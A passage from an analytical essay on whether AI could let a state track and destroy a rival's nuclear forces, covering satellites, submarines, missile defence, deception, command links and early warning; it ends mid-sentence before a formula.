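A tracking system for a large country would have to rely heavily on radar. Cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30% of the time on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. Radar works at night and through cloud, but a satellite in low orbit soon passes out of view of its target, so continuous coverage takes many satellites.

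| Source of the estimate | Satellites | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Budget Office, 2007 | 21 | Images of a given area 20–40% of the time | $66–95 billion over 20 years |
| Fetter and Sankaran, for higher coverage | 88 | Images 75% of the time | About $1 billion for each added satellite |
| MacDonald, 2021 | 50 or more | Enough to track launchers for an attack | A few hundred billion dollars |

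The last row comes from MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the most thorough of these studies. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran repeated random simulations to see how often each would detect a launcher. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and how many weapons it would need to cover the area where the launcher could be. He applied this to two opponents based on real nuclear forces, one as strong as the attacker and one weaker. He found that even if a state paid for such a system, its enemy could defeat it with countermeasures that are cheap or already available.

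Small commercial radar satellites may have cut the cost of watching a given area by only half or less, before allowing for inflation. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each can scan only about a hundredth of the area that a satellite in the 2007 study could. Matching one large satellite, which costs about $1 billion, would therefore take about 100 small ones, at a total of $0.5–1 billion. Small satellites have other advantages, such as forcing an enemy to shoot down many more of them, and Fetter and Sankaran still think that hundreds or thousands could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

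#### Why the studies disagree

Long and Green criticise earlier sceptics for considering only satellite radar and ignoring intercepted signals, drones and ground sensors. MacDonald's thesis is open to the same objection, but his later *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) analysed several sensing technologies working together. It reached much the same conclusion, that simple changes in how crews operate can keep launchers safe today and that technical countermeasures can do so in the near future.

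The main disagreement is about how competent the defender is. Long and Green describe Soviet crews who used their radios and followed patterns. MacDonald argues that current scholarship assumes owners will operate their launchers badly, and so vastly underestimates how hard the launchers would be to track. Militaries often do operate badly. In 1960 the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall called Soviet bombers "sitting ducks" because crews needed six to eight hours to load them. But an attacker could not count on the enemy repeating its peacetime mistakes in a crisis, when it would have strong reasons to stop using its radios and change its routes. Long and Green's evidence shows what American intelligence might achieve against a careless opponent it had watched for years, but MacDonald's modelling is the better guide to a strike on a careful one.

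The defender also has to disperse its launchers before an attack. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, because doing so would be alarming in any crisis. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, observes that in peacetime Russia and China keep theirs in garrison, where they are fixed targets. Much of the debate about tracking is therefore irrelevant to a complete surprise attack, when the launchers' safety depends on whether anyone orders them to move in time.

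### Missile submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Low-frequency sound can travel a long way, but the ocean distorts it and adds background noise. Winter-Levy said in his 80,000 Hours interview that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater.

The United States nevertheless tracked Soviet missile submarines very well for part of the Cold War. Long and Green explain that early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to reach the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States had laid a network of underwater microphones there, which could pick up a submarine hundreds of miles away because sound at a certain depth bends back and forth without losing much clarity. The microphones gave a rough position, and a quiet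 American submarine then followed the Soviet one, sometimes for its whole patrol. In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed missiles with enough range to be fired from its own coastal waters, which its navy could defend and where the microphones worked much less well. American admirals still expressed confidence in the 1980s, partly because the United States had tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed.

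Ludvik points out that Lieber and Press also have to rely on this Cold War record, because navies keep the performance of modern submarines and sensors secret. That record shows how vulnerable submarines once were and could become again, but not how vulnerable they are now.

Geography still favours some navies over others. American submarines sail straight into the open Atlantic or Pacific, and Fetter and Sankaran calculate that they could patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russia. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home, which leaves less water to search, and a Chinese boat heading for the open Pacific may have to pass through a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. But a navy can best protect its submarines and sabotage an enemy's sensors in its home waters. Winter-Levy cites Tom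 Stefanick, a specialist in anti-submarine warfare, who worked through the likely moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

#### New sensors and undersea drones

Pimpale is more optimistic about finding submarines. He argues that a large fleet of satellites could use radar to detect the waves submarines make, and lasers to detect the submarines themselves at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found.

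Fetter and Sankaran, drawing on a 1987 book by Stefanick, doubt that radar satellites could find submarines by the waves they make. A submarine moving fast at shallow depth raises the surface by 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect this in its most detailed mode, but only if the attacker already knew where to point it, because its resolution is about ten times worse when it scans a large area. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres, as a crew trying to hide would, makes no detectable waves. Lasers don't depend on waves, but they need clear weather, so an attacker using them can't count on seeing every submarine at the same time.

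Magnetic detection faces a different limit, its short range. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and quantum sensors can detect disturbances a thousand times fainter than ordinary instruments can. But the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a thousandfold gain in sensitivity extends the range only tenfold, from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres. Natural variations in the Earth's field are also many times stronger than the signal. Machine learning might help separate the signal from these variations, but it cannot recover a signal too faint for the sensor to measure.

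Fetter and Sankaran then consider a reliable sensor with a range of 5 kilometres. Each sensor would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole American patrol area continuously would take nearly four million of them. Scanning it once a day would take about 10,000 aircraft drones, roughly the number of airliners in flight at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, roughly the number of ships at sea. But a position from a daily scan can be a day old. In that time a submarine moving at 5 knots can travel about 220 kilometres, which leaves around 150,000 square kilometres to search again.

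Following a submarine takes far fewer drones than searching for it, but each drone has to keep up with the submarine for weeks or months. Fetter and Sankaran judge that only a nuclear-powered drone would have the speed and endurance to do this. Pimpale considers the main obstacle at present to be getting drones to navigate and cooperate without a human operator. Better AI would make that possible, but battery power would still limit the drones.

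As with launchers, an attacker's best opportunity is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. In Pimpale's analysis, the attacker then has to find only those few submarines and hit the rest in port. That is a much smaller problem, but missing even one submarine could still ruin the attack.

### Conventional weapons

Better accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller weapons. The radius a warhead destroys grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so a missile that lands twice as close can destroy the same target with one-eighth of the power. Press writes that American ballistic missiles have become about four times as accurate since 1985, so a warhead with about 1/64 of the power would now be as effective against a hardened target. If this trend continues, he expects conventional weapons to threaten many targets that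 used to require nuclear ones. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, an article in a Yale journal, argues that existing conventional systems can already threaten silos.

Leaders would find a conventional strike easier to order than a nuclear one. Ludvik reports that in past crises, governments that considered attacking a nuclear arsenal strongly preferred conventional weapons. But a conventional warhead has to land almost exactly on its target, so an attacker who knows only the target's approximate position can't compensate by firing a barrage. Cruise missiles can also take hours to arrive, which gives a mobile launcher time to leave. Conventional weapons are therefore suited to stationary targets.

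On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small explosive drones to attack bombers standing in the open at several Russian air bases. It had smuggled the drones into Russia in trucks and launched them from near the bases. Some of the bombers were types that can carry nuclear weapons, though Russia was using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. The SBU said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, with around ten destroyed.

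The drones took minutes to arrive because the trucks had already carried them thousands of kilometres. AI had a supporting role. The SBU says that people flew the drones remotely and that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. Finding the targets did not require advanced ISR, because large bombers on a runway are visible in commercial satellite photographs.

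The attack shows that a state without nuclear weapons can cheaply destroy part of a nuclear force, but it is poor evidence that anyone could destroy an entire force that way. The operation took about a year and a half to prepare and reached neither silos nor submarines. A state trying to disarm Russia with smuggled drones would need many more trucks, and the discovery of any one of them could reveal the plan. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but leaders might react very differently if they thought an attack was the start of an attempt to disarm them.

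### Missile defence

Missile defence is the other way to limit damage. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at every warhead and their failures were independent, it would have a 96% chance of stopping each one, but it would run out after 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%. Decoys would lower these numbers, because they use up interceptors and because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next.

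Press believes that better radars are changing this. New American naval radars are about 35 times more sensitive than their predecessors, which he says would let a few ships protect an area as large as the United States. He also expects progress in telling warheads from decoys. But a radar's range grows with only the fourth root of its sensitivity, so a 35-fold improvement lets it detect the same object about 2.4 times further away. That greatly increases the area a ship can defend, but not the number of interceptors it carries. Press does not expect impenetrable defences, and thinks defences matter most against the few missiles left after a first strike.

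Russia and China are already working around these defences. Fetter and Sankaran explain that the main American interceptors work only above about 100 kilometres, because at lower altitudes heat blinds the sensors that guide them. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which a missile releases to fly through the upper atmosphere, cruise at 40 to 50 kilometres. Other interceptors work at that height but protect only small areas, such as an airfield.

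Hitting a missile while its engines are still burning would avoid both problems, since it has not yet released any decoys or gliders. But the engines burn for only three to five minutes. Interceptors on land or at sea might be close enough to North Korea to hit its missiles in that time, but Fetter and Sankaran know of no workable design for interceptors that could do the same to missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China. Interceptors in orbit could pass over any country, but most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, so Pimpale's plan calls for about 100,000.

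Putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit is physically possible, and launch costs have fallen a lot. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on a SpaceX Falcon Heavy, and it could fall to $500. AI could help assign interceptors to targets within seconds. It is less clear whether a state could build and replace that many interceptors more cheaply than its rival could add missiles, decoys or weapons to shoot the interceptors down.

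### Whether a lead in AI could overcome these limits

In 2025 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* devoted a special issue to whether new technologies will let major powers undermine each other's ability to retaliate. Its articles covered mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. Glaser's introduction, *The end of MAD?* (2025), summarises them as showing that American prospects for damage limitation are "poor and declining". This is nearly the reverse of the trend that Lieber and Press describe. Each side could be right about part of the problem, since sensors can improve while a rival's countermeasures and arsenal grow faster. Bracken mentions a 2019 American intelligence forecast that China would double its nuclear forces within a decade, and suggests that China may have been reacting to AI-directed searches.

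Pimpale accepts that counterforce is too difficult today. He argues that the obstacles are more financial than physical, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment ten times cheaper to develop and build. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's costs stay the same, the advantage passes to the side with better AI. But that example assumes a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would lower the interceptor's cost only to that of the missile, and would lower the cost of MacDonald's radar system from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions.

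Pimpale's own figures leave the tenfold saving in doubt. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending, administration and sales 21 to 22%, and production and operations 31 to 51%. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale replies in part that components are expensive because of the engineering work behind them. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Larger savings are therefore possible, but they would require changes at factories and suppliers as well as faster engineering.

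Lower costs would also help an attacker less at sea than on land. A tenfold saving could pay for hundreds of radar satellites, which would seriously threaten mobile launchers. But a slow, deep submarine produces no waves for satellites to detect, and 100,000 underwater drones would be an immense project even at a tenth of the price. Pimpale's argument would apply to submarines only if AI discovered a better way to detect them or the attacker struck when almost none were at sea.

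That is partly why Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime most feasible, when launchers are in their garages and most submarines are in port. The attacker's weapons would arrive in under ten minutes, and he thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly consider attacks on forces that are already hiding. They stress that an attacker would have to find every submarine, launcher and silo at the same moment, while the other side jammed, deceived and sabotaged its sensors. A defender could make itself much less vulnerable to a surprise attack by keeping more of its force on patrol whenever it noticed a rival building the satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes, which would be hard to conceal.

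The other big difference between them is time. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to build all this after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and that it could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. A lead that short would end long before the state finished building, so his scenario requires the lead to grow and stay large. He thinks this might happen if governments stop AI secrets from leaking between laboratories and better AI speeds up the development of its successors.

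AI is advancing faster than he assumed. He expected systems that could complete software tasks lasting several days to arrive in the early 2030s, but by the end of 2026 leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This brings his scenario closer only if one country gets well ahead of the other, because a rival with similar AI could use it to hide its weapons and build more. Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that defenders will usually have time to respond. They accept that a sudden acceleration in AI could change their conclusion, and that a state might briefly gain the ability to track its rival's submarines, as the United States did in the Cold War. But they think this ability would be of little use unless the rival's launchers and silos were exposed at the same time.

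## Using AI to keep a retaliatory force alive

A defender can use the same AI as its attacker but needs less from it, since a few hidden weapons that can still receive an order may be enough to retaliate. Most of the jobs a defender might give AI can also be done by cheaper methods that armies used long before computers, so AI has to be compared with methods such as camouflage paint, tunnels, and dice for making unpredictable choices.

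### Movement and readiness

Suppose each mobile launcher has ten hiding places and the attacker can spare one warhead per launcher. If crews use the ten places equally, the attacker hits 10% of the launchers. If each crew spends half its time at a favourite place, the attacker hits half of the launchers by aiming there.

Rolling dice to decide where each mobile launcher goes next would keep an enemy from predicting its movements. AI might still help, because a real schedule has to allow for weak bridges, fuel, repairs and crew sleep, and planners who balance these by hand tend to fall back into habits. A state could train a model on its own movement records, have it predict where each launcher will go next, and change the schedule until the predictions fail. But an enemy might steal that schedule from a central computer, which it couldn't do if each move were decided by dice just before it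 happened.

Adding hiding places helps no matter how crews choose among them. In 1979 the Carter administration planned to shuffle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have had to attack every shelter. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. Tunnels hide launchers from overhead sensors, but a launcher usually has to come out to fire, and an attacker can target the entrances.

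Crews also want to know when enemy satellites can see them. Orbits are predictable, so ordinary software can work this out. Fetter and Sankaran report that the American company Planet has 21 high-resolution camera satellites, which together pass over a given place about six times a day. The gaps average four hours, in which a launcher travelling at 40 km/h could cover 160 kilometres. Planet plans up to 30 passes a day, which would cut the average gap to 48 minutes and the distance to 32 kilometres. AI could help crews fit their journeys into short, irregular gaps, but it can't create gaps when some satellite is always overhead. Drones and spies, unlike satellites, don't follow a timetable.

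Some radars detect moving vehicles by comparing their echoes with those from the ground around them. A launcher can avoid this kind of detection by parking, which requires no extra equipment. Driving slowly may not be enough, because Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars moving at only 8 km/h.

Mobile launchers are vulnerable when they leave their garrison. Fetter and Sankaran warn that even with too few satellites to follow launchers on the road, an enemy could detect preparations to move them and might be tempted to strike first. A state can make such preparations less informative by sending launchers out at random times throughout the year, if it has the fuel and can tolerate the extra wear.

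Wear matters because a weapon under repair may be an easy target. Britain has four missile submarines and tries to always keep at least one at sea. If an enemy had a 10% chance of finding each submarine on patrol, a second boat at sea would cut the chance of it finding every boat on patrol from 10% to 1%, provided the boats didn't share a weakness. Software that predicts which part will fail next could get boats back to sea sooner. Airlines can train such software on records from thousands of similar engines, but a navy with four submarines has few breakdowns to learn from. More spare parts, dry docks and skilled workers would probably speed up repairs more than the software would.

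### Disguises and decoys

The best way to hide a mobile missile may be to make its launcher look like an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM carried in a vehicle that looked from the outside like a common semi-trailer truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar trucks on Soviet roads.

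Such a truck would also fool image-recognition software, even if its owner knew nothing about how the software worked. A more high-tech option is to paint the launcher with a pattern designed to confuse a neural network, as researchers have done with stop signs to fool self-driving cars. But a defender can only test its patterns on substitutes for the adversary's network, and a human analyst might notice the unusual paint. Changing disguises often is a better use of the same research. Fetter and Sankaran cite experiments in which networks trained on one kind of image distortion handled it better than people did, but performed extremely badly on a kind they had not seen.

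Deception can work even when nobody intends it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers had to make 11 changes to the software before it worked against those missiles. An attacker attempting a disarming strike would have no time to make such changes.

AI may help most with radio deception. Crews can already make their messages harder to intercept by using landlines, lasers or short bursts that hop between frequencies. Fetter and Sankaran suggest also flooding the enemy with false messages. Generative AI could produce many transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and a state could fairly cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. An analyst would eventually recognise a repeated recording, but a language model could vary the messages by giving each imaginary unit its own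 routine, complaints and mistakes.

Two ways of protecting submarines from magnetic detection do not depend on AI. Hundreds or thousands of cheap decoys could imitate a submarine's magnetic field or mask it. Navies also reduce the hull's magnetism, and outside experts commonly assume they can remove 95 to 99% of it. Because the field weakens with the cube of distance, this would shorten a magnetic sensor's range by a factor of roughly three to five.

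### Whether deception can keep up with detection

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist makes the fullest argument that AI may favour the side hiding its launchers. An attacker has to infer the full list of enemy launchers from ambiguous evidence, and the defender can manufacture more of it. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing the book, explains that Geist thinks total awareness is unreachable because of the problem of reasoning under uncertainty. Some of the limits concern what an attacker can know, and others concern the categories it uses. For example, software that classifies vehicles as either missile launchers or trucks will go wrong when a launcher is built as a truck.

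Geist's central idea is the "fog-of-war machine", a system that combines faked images and recordings, false signals and radar deception to give the enemy a misleading picture. AI would coordinate these deceptions. An inflatable launcher may look right in a photograph, but it also needs a plausible engine temperature, radio traffic and reason for being there. In a review headed "More Data Is Not the Answer", Lin (2025) calls the book essential reading.

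In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, predicts that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France will all lose the ability to hide their retaliatory forces at about the same time, 20 to 25 years later, because all of them are pursuing the same sensors and software. They would then be under pressure to fire any of their weapons before an enemy destroyed them, as they are now with missiles in exposed silos. Gottemoeller allows that equal exposure might be stable, but she sees danger in the years when one country is ahead. She had long doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent, but quantum sensing made her less sure. Fetter and Sankaran's later calculations suggest that her original doubts were right for the open ocean, so her forecast is more convincing for launchers on land than for submarines.

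The dispute over launchers depends partly on how many kinds of sensor the defender has to fool at once. Suppose an attacker uses cameras, radar and radio receivers, and each correctly flags 95% of launchers but also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary trucks. Their errors are independent, and there are 1,000 trucks per launcher. The attacker must decide how many sensors have to flag a vehicle before treating it as a target. The last column assumes the defender has hidden its launchers completely from one of the three sensors.

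| Sensors that must agree | False targets per launcher | Chance of finding all 100 launchers | Same chance with one sensor fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 30 | 99% | 78% |
| At least two | 0.3 | 48% | under 0.01% |
| All three | 0.001 | under 0.001% | 0% |

If the attacker strikes only when all three sensors agree, the defender can defeat the strike by fooling one of them. If the attacker acts on any single sighting, the defender has to fool all three, which is much harder. But the attacker then has to hit about 3,000 false targets, roughly twice the number of warheads that New START let each side deploy, as well as the 100 launchers. Decoys would add more false targets. A defender is therefore safest with both disguises and decoys, and is more vulnerable to an attacker with warheads to spare.

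The defender can't easily tell whether any of this works. It can buy commercial satellite images of its own launchers and run recognition software on them, which is cheap and would catch careless mistakes. But it has no way to run this test with an enemy's secret sensors, and an enemy that had seen through a disguise would keep quiet about it.

Geist's argument gives a president considering an attack good reason to distrust any claim to have located every launcher. But the defender can't see that distrust, and may prefer to build more missiles, which it can count. Fetter and Sankaran are similarly unsure whether leaders will consider camouflage and deception sufficient without a larger arsenal.

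### Poseidon and weapons without crews

Russia's Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, meant to attack coastal targets such as ports. President Vladimir Putin unveiled it in March 2018 as one of several weapons that could get around American missile defences. On 29 October 2025 he said that a submarine had launched one the day before and that its reactor had started. A few days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry it. By the end of 2025 Russia had announced tests of Poseidon but not its entry into service, and outsiders had little evidence to check the claims about its speed and range.

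The weapon makes sense mainly for retaliation. Its reactor should let it cross an ocean, and missile interceptors can't stop it. At 60 knots, which is within the range of published estimates, a journey of 6,000 kilometres would take more than two days, far too long for a disarming strike. A torpedo moving that fast would also be noisy. At a quieter 10 knots, the same journey would take about two weeks.

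How much Poseidon helps Russia's retaliatory force survive depends on where it waits. If it stays aboard its submarine until the launch order comes, it is only as safe as that submarine, and Russia already has submarines that carry missiles. If it waits alone in the deep ocean, the enemy has more and smaller objects to find. But commanders then have to send it orders through seawater, where even very low radio frequencies penetrate only tens of metres and carry little information.

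A submarine's crew can question a garbled order, repair a receiver or decide that something is wrong. A drone that has lost contact can only follow its software, so its designers have to choose in advance whether it should wait, return home or attack. If it waits or returns, an enemy can neutralise it by cutting its communications. If it attacks, a broken antenna could start a nuclear war. More capable AI might diagnose the broken antenna, but it would still be deciding without a human whether to use a nuclear weapon.

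Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expected states that worry about their second-strike capability to find risky automation more attractive, and Russia's anxiety about missile defence fits that pattern. A state with a secure submarine force has little reason to take the same risk.

### Getting the order through

Surviving weapons also need a command system that can send them an order. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) lists four functions of the American system. It has to detect and describe an attack, bring the president and advisers together, send the forces an authenticated order, and keep control of whatever forces survive. The last function matters most to a state that plans to ride out an attack, because its command system has to keep working after an enemy has tried to destroy it. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux,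 2023) argues that weaknesses in command systems undermine a common assumption in the literature that a secure second-strike capability is easy to obtain.

The survivor formula can account for this. Suppose a state has 20 weapons, each with an even chance of surviving an attack. The chance of losing them all is about one in a million. But if every order depends on one link with a 90% chance of working after the attack, the chance of no retaliation is 10%. A second, independent link cuts it to 1%, and a third to 0.1%. Hiding the weapons better would make almost no difference. American planners also measure the reliability of their command procedures. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 military instruction that treats NC3 as a system to test and score.

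The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* reports that during the Cold War the US Air Force seriously worried about a nuclear attack on Washington, the telephone network, the power grid and command centres, which could have made American retaliation weaker and less coordinated. Jones (2019) concludes in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that stopping a country from using its nuclear forces could be the key to limiting damage, but could also provoke unexpected actions by its leaders and any forces that still work.

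#### Acton on vulnerable command systems

In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment finds the American, Chinese and Russian command systems all vulnerable. He is mainly concerned with inadvertent escalation, such as when a state mistakes cyber espionage for preparations to disarm it. In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), he warns that losing a single early-warning satellite could interrupt continuous American monitoring. The Trump administration had threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to attacks on the command system. Acton agreed with the administration about the problem but thought this threat was the wrong solution.

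In another 2018 paper, Acton writes that China and Russia increasingly worried that they could not deter a non-nuclear American first strike, partly because US missile defences might intercept the weapons that survived. The United States had little reason to fear that either country could disarm it, but he thought this could change, most likely if American links to nuclear forces became vulnerable.

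However, a command system can still get an order through even if some of its parts are vulnerable. Losing a warning satellite would be alarming, but it would not stop a submarine at sea from retaliating. Acton also wrote the article on command systems in the 2025 special issue that Glaser introduced, so Glaser's pessimism about damage limitation extends to attacks on those systems.

#### Satellites, aircraft and letters

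Fetter and Sankaran see large groups of small satellites as the most promising way to strengthen command links. The United States has relied on a few big communication satellites in high orbits. By April 2024 SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites in low orbits, connected by lasers that an enemy can't jam. With 30,000 satellites, about two dozen would be high in the sky above any point on Earth, and one rocket could replace 60. Similar satellites could broadcast navigation signals about a thousand times stronger than GPS, which would help mobile launchers and submarines fix their positions despite jamming.

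Having many satellites doesn't protect a network against every kind of attack. Just before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia used malicious software to disable modems on the Viasat satellite network, and extra satellites would not have kept those modems working. A nuclear explosion in space could also damage many satellites at once, as the American Starfish Prime test did in 1962. And if conventional forces depend on the same network as nuclear forces, an enemy has a reason to attack it in a conventional war.

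AI could help route messages around damage and switch frequencies when an enemy jams one. A report from the CSIS think tank discusses "cognitive" radios that sense which frequencies are in use, and says such techniques could make NC3 more resilient. It adds that tactical forces will also use these techniques, so a country might struggle to show a rival which links are nuclear.

Older methods serve much of the same purpose. The National Interest's *Would America Survive a Nuclear First Strike?* reports that the United States kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock during the Cold War, then replaced it with one on the ground at 15 minutes' notice. Congressman Don Bacon, who once commanded the airborne post, wants airborne or mobile posts back. He has a point if a submarine's missile can arrive in ten minutes, as Pimpale describes. British prime ministers use a cheaper method, writing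 letters to the commanders of their missile submarines, who open them only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government.

### AI hacking and isolated networks

AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nuclear forces depend on many contractors, satellite operators and other organisations with ordinary networks, which therefore face more capable attackers.

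A model's success against ordinary networks is only weak evidence that it could succeed against a nuclear network with no internet connection. An attacker first has to find a way in, perhaps through a supplier, a maintenance laptop or an insider. Old command equipment may also run unusual software that no outsider has seen.

Even isolated systems can be attacked, as Stuxnet showed by 2010 when it reached an isolated Iranian uranium plant. Fetter and Sankaran also write that in the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door that could have let an intruder send launch orders to American submarines. They add that the Pentagon has more recently found serious cyber vulnerabilities in new weapons, including the Columbia-class missile submarine and the Sentinel ICBM. New command systems may have similar flaws. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) observes that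 the modernisation of American NC3 has received less attention than the modernisation of the weapons.

To prevent retaliation, an attacker that got into the enemy's systems would still have to disable several different links at a chosen moment and keep them disabled. Fetter and Sankaran note that a state can hardly test such an attack on its enemy's real systems in peacetime. They doubt that having cyber weapons would lead a state to launch a preventive first strike, though they think a state that had already decided to attack might use them in the hope of reducing the damage it suffers. The Viasat attack disabled thousands of modems, but Ukraine's forces kept fighting. AI can find flaws faster, including for defenders who want to repair them, but it doesn't let an attacker rehearse against the real target.

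The more immediate danger is that leaders stop trusting their own systems. An enemy could disable one component and claim, truthfully or not, that it could disable the rest. Fetter and Sankaran warn that leaders who merely believe an enemy has compromised their command system might take highly destabilising countermeasures. Better hacking tools make that belief more plausible and harder to disprove. In *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, Matteucci advises the United States to prepare for false or missing information and for attacks that it can't immediately attribute. A state that plans to ride out an attack therefore has a strong reason to keep at least one simple communications link that shares no software with the others.

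## Using AI in early warning, and why launch timing matters

A state with hidden nuclear weapons and a working communications link to them can still retaliate if it learns of an attack only when the first warheads land. Without these, it needs warning while the missiles are still in the air. AI could make warning faster, more accurate or both, but the value of each improvement depends on whether the state plans to launch before the attack arrives.

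### From sensor to leader

*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes the American warning process. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's engines and send an alert to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. Military analysts there check that the detection is genuine, compare it with ground-based radar data, and confirm the missile's path and likely target. They dismiss alerts they judge false and quickly report those they judge real to military and political leaders, who decide how to respond.

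The satellites detect heat and the radars detect reflected radio waves, so the same thing is less likely to fool both. But a radar can't see a missile until it rises above the horizon, so confirmation comes some time after the first alert. It comes even later for hypersonic gliders, which fly lower than ballistic missiles.

Russia places the human check differently. According to Hruby and Miller, an automatic warning goes to the leadership while a duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is an error. A Russian leader might therefore receive a warning and an officer's claim that it is false at the same time.

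Much of this work already relies on conventional automation. American radars calculate where missiles came from and where they will land, and trained staff make the final check. AI could help distinguish a missile's heat from other sources, match satellite detections to radar tracks, and summarise the results for leaders. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) adds that AI could look for unusual readings that reveal a faulty sensor, since technical failures have caused several false nuclear alarms. It also warns that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that the software may lack.

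In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, asked Congress to support a "human on the loop" for detecting nuclear missiles. A person on the loop supervises the machine and can intervene, but the machine doesn't wait for approval at each step. O'Shaughnessy wanted this arrangement for its speed. His proposal concerned detection, so a pledge to keep humans in control of launch decisions would not rule it out.

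### Who needs the extra minutes

Suppose it takes five minutes to recognise and check an attack, and another five to get an order to the missiles and fire them. If the enemy's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, leaders have 20 minutes to decide. Software that cut the first step to one minute would give them 24. If the missiles come from a nearby submarine and take ten minutes, the same software would give leaders four minutes instead of none. That is still far less than the 15 minutes Pimpale thinks they need to assess an attack and order a reply.

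These minutes are decisive only for a state prepared to launch on warning. A state that can ride out an attack might use them to get leaders to shelter or bombers into the air, but its ability to retaliate doesn't depend on having that time. It can wait to see whether anything explodes, and then take hours to work out who attacked and how to respond.

Launch on warning suits a counterforce state that keeps accurate missiles in silos, because the silos are obvious targets and firing early may destroy enemy weapons that are still on the ground. But a state with a small, vulnerable force may also adopt it. In the earlier example, a state with 20 weapons, each with a 99% chance of destruction, had an 82% chance of losing them all. Launching on warning would avoid that loss without the expense of submarines or more missiles, so even a state that wants only minimum deterrence can depend on a decision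 made in minutes.

SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, observed in 2025 that short flight times between neighbours such as India and Pakistan leave leaders less time to decide and put more pressure on them to retaliate. Horowitz (2026) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that feeling vulnerable might make automation more tempting to North Korea and even Pakistan, though he says only future evidence can settle this.

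Horowitz also describes how AI could shorten launch decisions even if it is not used in early warning. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to launch.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how good the sensors are. Suppose, for illustration, that each time the system checks, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way. The system detects 99% of attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000. In 10 million checks, it would detect 99 out of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms, or 9%, would be real.

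This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. If P is the chance of an attack before the alarm, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

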